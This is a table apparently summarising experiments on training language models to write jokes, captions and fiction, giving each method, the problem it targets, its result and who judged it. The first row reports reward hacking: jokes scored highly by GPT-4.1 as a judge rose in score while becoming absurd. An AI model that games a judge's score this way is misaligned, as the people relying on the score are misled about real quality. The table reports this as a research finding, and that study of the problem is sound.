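| Reward jokes that GPT-4.1 scores highly | No answer key | Scores rose, but the jokes became absurd | GPT-4.1, and the experimenter informally |
| Reward captions with Lange's judge | No answer key | No gain over imitation | 46 people |
| Train on Codenames | No answer key | Small gains on 20 of 23 measures for the largest model | Answer keys, automatic measures and AI judges |
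| Ask for several answers with probabilities | Narrowing of output | 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety | Measures of variety |
| Train GPT-4o on one author's books | Habits from later training, lack of experience | AI passages judged better written: from 27% to 58% among experts, and from 57% to 70% among the public | 28 experts and 516 members of the public |
| Train a small model on jokes chosen by Llama | Habits from later training | Third of 15 models | Two AI judges, with three people checking 60 pairs |
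| Train that model further on Llama's preferences | No answer key | No gain | Two AI judges |
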